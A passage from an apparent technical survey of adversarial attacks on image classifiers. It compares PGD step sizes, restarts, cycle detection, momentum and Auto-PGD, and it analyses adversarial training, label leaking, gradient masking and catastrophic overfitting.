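Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start with 20 restarts and equal computation on three adversarially trained networks:

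| Data | Accuracy, uniform starts | Accuracy, output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

Diversified starts greatly reduced the computation needed on CIFAR-10. A tuned PGD attack with uniform starts took 180 runs of 1,000 steps to lower accuracy to 44.51%, while the diversified attack in the table used 20 runs of 20 steps. With 150 steps per run, the diversified attack lowered accuracy to 44.00%, only half a point below the tuned attack's result.

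On MNIST, the choice of start made almost no difference. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network is less non-linear, so starts spread across the box already produce more varied outputs. With 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, their attack lowered accuracy on this network to 88.13%, just below the 88.21% that tuned PGD had reached from uniform starts.

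## Step size, number of steps and cycling

The step size α and the number of steps T determine how far PGD can move and how closely it follows the loss. Long steps reintroduce much of FGSM's linearisation error, while short steps keep this error small, but T of them may be too few to cross the box.

### The trade-off

An attack that starts at the clean image can change a colour value by at most T·α, so it can reach the edge of the box only if

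T·α ≥ ε.

After a random start, a value may begin at one edge of its allowed range and need to reach the other, which requires T·α ≥ 2ε. Even then, the attack can fall short because a value that first moves the wrong way needs extra steps to come back.

The two-input example, with L = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂ and ε = 1, shows both kinds of failure. The table gives the highest loss the attack reaches in ten steps from the clean input. The maximum loss over the box is 2.5.

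| α | T·α | Highest loss in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

With α = 0.02, the attack covers only a fifth of the distance to the edge. With α = 0.1, it can just reach the edge, but its first three steps raise δ₂, which should be lowered, and it runs out of steps while lowering it again. With α = 0.6, the first step leads to (0.6, 0.6), where both gradient components are negative, so the second step returns to (0, 0). The attack then alternates between these two points however long it runs. With α = 1, it alternates between the clean input and the FGSM corner, where the loss is −0.5, so it never improves on its starting point.

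Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks take 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so the step size α is ε/4. Later work often keeps α = ε/4 and changes only the number of steps T. Some evidence supports this choice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks. Of the fixed-step attacks, the one that most often gave the lowest accuracy used ε/4 with momentum.

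### An attack that stopped short

When T·α is too small, PGD can be a weaker attack than single-step FGSM. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked small neural networks that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. They rescaled every input feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.30, and averaged the network's accuracy over this range. On the phishing data, the average was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD.

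Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01. To find out why it was weak, they varied the step size and kept the ten steps. These are the results for UNSW-NB15, a data set of network traffic:

| Attack | Largest possible change to a feature before clipping | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 71.3% |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
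| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weakness at a budget of 0.033 to clipping. They argue that ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the box, and that the projection keeps the attack from ever reaching the edge, which FGSM reaches in one step. At a budget of 0.30, they write, the ten steps add up to exactly ε and PGD recovers its strength.

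This explanation doesn't work. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Clipping also places an overshooting feature on the edge of the box, not inside it. And longer steps overshoot more, so if clipping were the problem, they would make PGD weaker, but the table shows that they make it stronger.

Too little total movement fits the results much better. With α = 0.01, PGD can't reach the edge at any budget above 0.10, which covers six of the nine non-zero budgets. If it starts at the clean input, it produces the same perturbation at all six. PGD overtakes FGSM between α = 0.02 and α = 0.05, and the total movement passes 0.30 in the same interval. The effect therefore has little to do with security data or feature scaling, although Rajhans and Khawarev consider it specific to data of this kind. An image attack with the same ratio of T·α to ε would be limited in the same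 way.

They recommend setting α = ε/T separately for each budget. The attack could then reach the edge of the ε-ball, but, as with images, only if every step went in the same direction.

### The logit pairing claims

In 2018, default attack settings made a much more prominent defence look robust. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow added a training penalty for any difference between a network's logits on an image and on its adversarial version. Logits are the class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Kannan et al. reported that the penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result at the time.

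Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released network at the same budget of 16/255. Like the original evaluation, they used targeted attacks, which try to make the model choose a particular wrong class. Raising the number of steps in the defence's own evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Their own PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, lowered accuracy to 0.6% and made the model choose the attacker's class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

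Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may describe different networks. On the released network, the defence only delayed the attack. Engstrom and colleagues found that PGD took more steps to converge on it than on an ordinary network, but at ε = 16/255 it reduced the accuracy of both to roughly 0%.

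Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to two less compute-intensive variants from the same paper. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the reported success of clean logit pairing surprising because the paired images often belong to different classes.

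Mosbach and colleagues started with the usual PGD settings, then searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, and finally added restarts. On MNIST (ε = 0.3), they went from 40 steps of 0.01 to 200 steps of about 0.2, and then to 10,000 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet (ε = 16/255), they went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255, and then to 100 restarts. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Training method | Data | Default settings | Longer and more steps | With restarts as well |
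|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing (released network) | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the released logit-pairing network seemed 6.3 points more robust than the adversarially trained one under the default attack, but it was 12.7 points less robust under the strongest attack. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised robustness by only 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it by 2.3 points on MNIST.

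Too little total movement can't explain these failures, because the default settings satisfied T·α ≥ ε on both data sets. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found many local maxima close together. With short steps, the attack can get stuck at one of these, while longer steps may carry it past. Restarts helped for a similar reason, since for some digits only a few of the 10,000 random starts led to a high loss.

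The strongest MNIST attack allowed up to two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. Few evaluations have enough compute for this. But a single run of 200 longer steps needs only five times as many gradients as the default, and it lowered the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network by more than 30 points.

### How a fixed step leads to cycles

More steps help only while the attack keeps reaching new points. PGD with a fixed step size computes each point from the previous one alone. If the model is deterministic and the attack returns to a point it visited p steps earlier, it will therefore repeat the same p points forever. If the model adds random noise to its computations, the attack can leave the cycle, because the same point may then give a different gradient.

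Sign steps allow each colour value only a few positions. With α = ε/4 and a clean start, there are nine between −ε and ε, except for values near the ends of the pixel range. Because the number of combinations is finite, the attack must eventually repeat one exactly. But an image with 3,072 colour values has so many combinations that finiteness alone doesn't guarantee an early repeat.

The attack starts repeating points sooner because most values get stuck at the edge of the box. Suppose ε = 1, α = 0.25, and the loss always rises with δ₁ but peaks at δ₂ = 0.1. From the clean input, δ₁ climbs to 1 in four steps and stays there, because clipping undoes every further step. δ₂ alternates between 0 and 0.25, which are on opposite sides of the peak, so from the fourth step on the attack visits only the points (1, 0) and (1, 0.25).

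In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed this behaviour on real networks. They ran PGD on Carmon2019, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled images. In one run that ended in a two-point cycle, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. For vectors of plus and minus ones, this similarity is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of signs that differ, so about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. The other 85% stayed the same, so those colour values must have been at their limits, or they would have kept moving.

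The cycles that Doldo and colleagues found all lay on the boundary of the box. Some contained more than two points, and cycles of four or more were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) than on ImageNet. Two runs on Carmon2019 began to cycle only after 845 and 934 steps.

### Stopping at the first repeat

Doldo and colleagues used these cycles to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short fingerprint (a hash) of every perturbation it has tried, and stops when the model misclassifies the image or a fingerprint repeats. Stopping at a repeat can't change the outcome, because the remaining steps would only revisit points that have already failed.

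They tested the method on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with α = ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection did not change robust accuracy on any network. The savings below are relative to a PGD attack that already stops when it succeeds, so they come entirely from the images it failed to break.

| Data | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
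| ImageNet | 5 | 42% on one, 90–92% on four |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% on two, about 96% on two |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% on Carmon2019, 95–96% on two |

On eight of the 12 networks, the typical unbroken image reached a repeat within 33 to 88 steps. On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no savings, more than half of the unbroken images went through all 1,000 steps without a repeat. Doldo and colleagues don't explain why these networks differ. Computing the fingerprints increased total running time by at most 2%.

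Once a run cycles, more steps won't take it to new points, but there may be a higher loss elsewhere in the box. In the two-input example with α = 0.6, the attack cycles with a loss of at most 0.18, although the box contains a point with a loss of 2.5. An evaluator can therefore stop the run and use the remaining steps for a new random start. Doldo and colleagues tried this on seven CIFAR networks with a total of 500 steps per image. It lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on two of the networks it didn't lower it.

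Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps helped even less, lowering robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points on these seven networks and by only 0.01, a single test image, on Carmon2019. For such networks, a single run gains little after several hundred steps at α = ε/4. This may not hold for networks with rugged loss surfaces, like the ones that Mosbach and colleagues broke.

### How soon an attack succeeds

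The images that PGD did break took few steps. The median was three steps on 11 of the networks and two on the other. Three steps of ε/4 can change a colour value by at most three quarters of the budget, so the typical broken image had an adversarial example well inside the box. The averages were higher, between 3 and 8 steps, because a few images took much longer.

The number of steps before the first wrong answer, called steps to failure, might also say something about how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with one small network design trained in three ways. One network saw only unaltered images in training, and two also saw adversarial examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts, they had these accuracies:

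| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded every step of the attack on 3,000 images per network. The average loss followed almost the same curve on the two adversarially trained networks. The similarity between successive gradients didn't track robustness either. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 on the more robust network trained at 0.2. The number of steps to failure ranked the networks more clearly. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step, the network trained at 0.1 failed at scattered times, and the network trained at 0.2 mostly survived all 20 steps.

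The comparison is weaker than it looks because these recordings used a budget of 0.1. The two adversarially trained networks are almost equally robust at that budget, so their loss curves should be similar. The gap of 60 points appears only at 0.2. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% and 89% of the images that the two networks classify correctly are still classified correctly after the attack at 0.1, so their steps to failure can't differ much either. Steps to failure may still be a useful diagnostic, but one small network design and one data set provide little evidence for it.

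### Momentum

A fixed-step attack gets trapped partly because it forgets every gradient after one step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) proposed keeping a running sum m of past gradients and stepping along its sign:

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Here gₜ is the input gradient at xₜ, and m starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence, since a gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary PGD. The attack divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm so that one unusually large gradient can't dominate the sum.

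Momentum was meant to steady the update direction and help the attack escape poor local maxima. In the earlier one-input example, L(δ) = 3δ − 8δ² + 6δ³ with ε = 1, the loss has a local maximum near 0.27 and its highest value at δ = 1. With α = 0.25, the attack without momentum moves to 0.25, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.25. With μ = 0.9, the running sum is 1 at the first step and 1.9 at the second. At 0.5 the gradient is negative and lowers the sum to 0.71, but the sum is still positive, so the attack continues to 0.75. The loss is rising again there, and the next step reaches the maximum at 1. Momentum doesn't always let the attack escape. With α = 0.2, the attack turns back at 0.6, just before the slope becomes positive at 0.62.

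With momentum, the next step depends on the running sum as well as the current point. The attack can therefore return to an earlier point without repeating the steps that followed it, so Doldo and colleagues' test for cycles doesn't apply.

The measured benefit of momentum on robust networks is small. Croce and Hein used a form of momentum that carries over part of the previous movement instead of the previous gradients. With α = ε/4, it lowered accuracy on Mądry's MNIST network from 90.88% to 90.29%, and on his CIFAR-10 network only from 44.83% to 44.81%.

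### Auto-PGD

With momentum, the attacker still has to choose the step size α. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust it during the run, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. They had found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that very small steps don't give better final results.

Halving the step size can restart progress. Suppose the loss has a smooth peak in one colour value, with curvature h, and the attack alternates between two points that lie α apart on either side of the peak. The closer point is at most α/2 away, so its loss is at most

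½h(α/2)² = hα²/8

below the peak. Halving α cuts this shortfall to a quarter. Starting with tiny steps would keep it small throughout, but then the attack could explore only a small part of the box.

APGD therefore starts with α = 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole box in one step. For an ℓ∞ budget, each update has two parts:

zₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ·sign(gₜ)),

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

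The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to the resulting point and adds a quarter of the previous movement.

At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
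- The attack didn't halve α at the last checkpoint, and its highest loss so far hasn't improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, APGD keeps its step size α only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the highest loss has improved. Whenever it halves α, it continues from the best point it has found so far.

The first condition catches an attack that alternates between two points, because at most half of its steps raise the loss. A cycle of four points could pass this test if the loss rose three times and then fell once. The second condition catches that cycle, because repeating the same points never improves on the highest loss.

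The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 steps, the first comes after 220, so the attack explores with large steps for longer. Croce and Hein found that longer runs of APGD raised the loss more slowly at first but ended at a higher value.

### Whether APGD beats a fixed step

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same computation, five runs of 100 steps. They tried PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy further than the best of these six versions on 32 networks. Averaged over all 43, accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD, which used momentum and α = ε/4.

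The average combines two very different situations. The table compares APGD with PGD without momentum on five of these networks. The last two rows show defences that differ from standard adversarial training. Feature scattering changes how the adversarial training examples are made, and hidden-space restriction constrains the network's internal representation of each class.

| Network | PGD, α = ε/10 | PGD, α = ε/4 | PGD, α = 2ε | APGD |
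|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Mądry's, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Hidden-space restriction, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

On the first three networks, ε/10 and ε/4 give nearly the same accuracy, and APGD improves on them by at most 1.5 points. On the two unusual defences, step size changes accuracy by 10 points or more, and 2ε works best. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients are a poor guide on such networks and that PGD with very long steps acts more like a random search. APGD still comes much closer to the best result on these networks than a fixed step of ε/4 does.

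Doldo and colleagues concluded the opposite, that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. On Carmon2019, they measured an accuracy of 69.35% under APGD and 62.02% under PGD with cycle detection. They also object that Croce and Hein's comparison put fixed-step PGD at a disadvantage, because it may have used some of its steps repeating cycles when it could have restarted from a new point.

Both groups tested the same network, with the same accuracy of 89.69% on unaltered images, so their figures for Carmon2019 can be set side by side:

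| Attack | Steps per image, at most | Doldo and colleagues | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = ε/4 | 500 | 62.02% | 61.86% |
| PGD, α = ε/4, new start after each cycle | 500 | 61.92% | – |
| APGD | 500 | 69.35% | 61.47% |
| APGD, one run | 100 | – | 61.74% |

The two groups agree on PGD to within 0.2 points but differ by almost 8 points on APGD. Croce and Hein's lower figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy, because an attack gives only an upper bound on it. Their APGD fooled the network on hundreds of test images where Doldo and colleagues' APGD failed, so Doldo and colleagues' 69.35% can't be the lowest accuracy that APGD can reach on this network. Croce and Hein's full ensemble of attacks lowered accuracy further, to 59.53%.

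Doldo and colleagues used an existing implementation of APGD without modification and don't explain why their result differs from the published figure. On three of the seven networks, APGD and PGD were within 1.3 points, and APGD was the stronger attack on two of these. On the other four, including Carmon2019, APGD was worse by 7 to 11 points. This split suggests a problem with particular runs, because a general weakness of APGD would more likely have produced a range of gaps.

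Their objection about wasted steps is fair in principle, but the waste made little difference in their own measurements. Starting again after each cycle lowered accuracy on Carmon2019 by only 0.1 points, to 61.92%, and a single APGD run with a fifth of the steps reached 61.74%. APGD's advantage over a fixed step of ε/4 with equal computation is small on this network, at 0.39 points.

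## What happens when networks are trained against one-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. This can lower the loss on these images either by making the network resist perturbations or by making the loss so non-linear near the original images that the attack no longer finds harmful perturbations. Training with one-step attacks often has the second effect. Training with PGD usually makes the loss closer to linear, so later attacks on the network have less non-linearity to correct for.

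### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation looks for parameters that make the loss small even at the worst perturbation. For each batch of images, training goes through three steps:

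1. Run the attack on every image with the current parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images with respect to θ, treating each δ as a constant.
3. Change θ by a small step against this gradient, as in ordinary training.

The second step simplifies the gradient by treating the perturbation δ as fixed, even though the attack would have found a different δ for a network with different parameters θ.

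### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut. For example, suppose θ is a single number between −1 and 1, δ lies in the same range, and L(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ². The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ², with slope 2θ. If δ is held constant at this value, the slope of L with respect to θ is 2δ, which also equals 2θ. The two slopes agree because the loss has zero slope in δ at its maximum, so when a small change in θ shifts the worst δ, that shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

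Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the box. By the theorem, when θ moves in a direction h, φ changes at a rate equal to the largest value of h·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) over all the perturbations δ that reach this maximum. If only one δ reaches it, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that δ.

The theorem assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable in θ and that the attack has found a global maximum. Neither assumption holds for PGD on a ReLU network. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks in the loss don't matter in practice because they occupy zero volume, so training almost never lands on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, which is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region, so the training step lowers the worst-case loss over that region, but this argument doesn't cover the rest of the box.

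Liang and colleagues use a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but it still needs at least one optimal perturbation. They point out that a suboptimal perturbation can give a gradient of zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Maini and colleagues also accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and rely on the fact that adversarial training works well in practice.

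When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the parameter gradient at one of them can also raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues state that such a step always lowers it, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the parameter gradients of the loss are (2, 1) at the first and (−1, 1) at the second. A step along (−2, −1) lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss rises.

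*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a remedy from 2023 called Danskin's Descent Direction. The method collects several adversarial examples for the same image and finds the best weighted average of their gradients. In the example, weights of one third and two thirds give an average of (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but near ties may be common, since Mądry and colleagues' study of the loss landscape found many separate maxima with similar losses.

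Regardless of what the theorem covers, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training, and their wide CIFAR-10 network ended up classifying every training image correctly under PGD. On test images, its accuracy under PGD was only 45.8%, so most of the remaining weakness is that this robustness carries over poorly to new images.

### What the attack steps cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. An attack with k steps adds k of each, so adversarial training takes about k + 1 times as long. Training takes about twice as long with FGSM, which has one step, and about eight times as long with the seven-step attack used by Mądry and colleagues. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack during training, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up.

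Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, report that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 83 hours to train. Using techniques from a fast-training competition, they cut seven-step training on a different network to 69 minutes and one-step training to 12 minutes. Adversarial training on larger data sets may only be feasible with the faster method, which is why researchers kept returning to one-step training after it had failed.

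### One-step training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Training examples | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

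The FGSM-trained network looks almost perfect when tested only with FGSM, but under PGD it does worse than the network with no defence. It also classifies FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, which is odd because FGSM is supposed to make images harder to classify.

The FGSM-trained network is also vulnerable to FGSM examples made on another network. Examples from an ordinary wide network reduced its accuracy to 53.7%. A single step of size ε can therefore fool it on many images, but its own gradient no longer gives the direction of that step.

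### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about y. Because FGSM is also a simple and predictable transformation of the image, a network trained on many such examples can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it.

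Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it didn't. On Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, 79 labels out of 10,000 leaked at ε = 0.3, too few to notice beside the errors the attack caused. On ImageNet, the effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing networks with FGSM on the true label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

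Label leaking explains the 95.1%, but it can't fully explain the collapse under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 network with a one-step attack that never uses the true label. This attack moves each image towards the class that the network considers least likely. At ε = 16, they measured these accuracies:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
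| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training still gave almost no protection against iterated attacks, even though there was no label to leak. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, without success, and suspected that success would require much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues' results partly support this suspicion. Very small MNIST networks trained with PGD learned to give the same answer for every image, and widening the CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

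### Curvature that spoils the linear step

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) give an explanation that doesn't depend on labels. One-step training minimises the loss at the point FGSM reaches, and the network's parameters determine both where that point is and the loss there. The training loss can therefore be close to zero either because no perturbation in the box is harmful or because the linear approximation of the loss is so poor that FGSM picks a harmless perturbation. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

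Very little curvature is enough to make FGSM miss the highest loss. Suppose one input value can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the loss rises from about 0 at δ = −1 to 3 at δ = 1. The slope is 1.6 except within 0.05 of the clean value, where it is −0.5. FGSM computes its gradient at δ = 0 and therefore moves to δ = −1, where the loss is about 0, instead of δ = 1, where it is 3.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 network by comparing the losses that one-step and iterative attacks reached on 1,000 images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's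 gradients were still large enough to use, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network, but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients vanish or become misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Training produced it unintentionally. One sign of it is that examples made on other networks worked better than those made on the network itself. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples made on itself and 36.3% on those made on an ordinary Inception v4.

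If the misleading region is small, a small random step before the gradient computation should escape it. In the one-value example, a uniformly random start avoids the region 95% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found that such a step greatly strengthened the one-step attack on their ImageNet networks. It barely affected Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, which scored 95.1% without the step and 95.0% with it. On that network, either the misleading region must extend further from the image, or the network must still recognise the perturbation despite the random step.

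As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples, some of which were made on other networks with fixed parameters so that training couldn't weaken them. The method improved resistance to transferred attacks and won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. It helps much less against white-box attacks, and Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

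### A random start and sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training in 2020 by starting FGSM from a random point in the box during training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
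| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

*Fast is better than free* concluded that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That holds if the comparison is with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack. But in the paper's own table, PGD training with the same fast-training techniques is 4.6 points more accurate under the same attack.

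Wong and colleagues named the failures in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. The network is fairly robust for a while, then loses nearly all of its accuracy under PGD within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Stopping training just before the collapse gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD with the clean start and 40.4% with the longest step, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped to about 71% in both cases.

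### What changes during the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured it by gradient alignment,

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ],

where cos is the cosine similarity and η is a uniformly random point in the box of allowed perturbations. If the gradient points the same way everywhere in the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. If the gradients at two points are typically perpendicular, it is close to 0.

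They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The collapse came at around epoch 23:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step was almost as effective as many. Afterwards, FGSM was nearly useless against this network. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network behaved the same way. The gradients show that the FGSM perturbations had become bad approximations of the worst case.

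Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters, each of which scans the image for a small pattern. During training, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Even slight noise then switched many of its ReLUs on, which changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify such filters in deep networks.

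They also explained why one-step training works at first. They proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18. The gradients FGSM relies on are therefore useful early in training and stop being useful later.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help by making the training examples more varied, since FGSM from the clean image produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every final perturbation to a corner. Training only on corners did not reduce accuracy under PGD, which was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

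Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d colour values, the average squared length after a random start, a step of size α and clipping is

d·(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

At α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, the perturbation is about as long as a step of 7/255 from the clean image. A shorter perturbation has a smaller linearisation error. At α = 2ε, the formula gives the full length of an FGSM step, which fits the collapse at α = 16/255 in Wong and colleagues' table.

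They then trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 without a random start. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full FGSM steps, so at this budget a shorter step worked about as well as the random start. The random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

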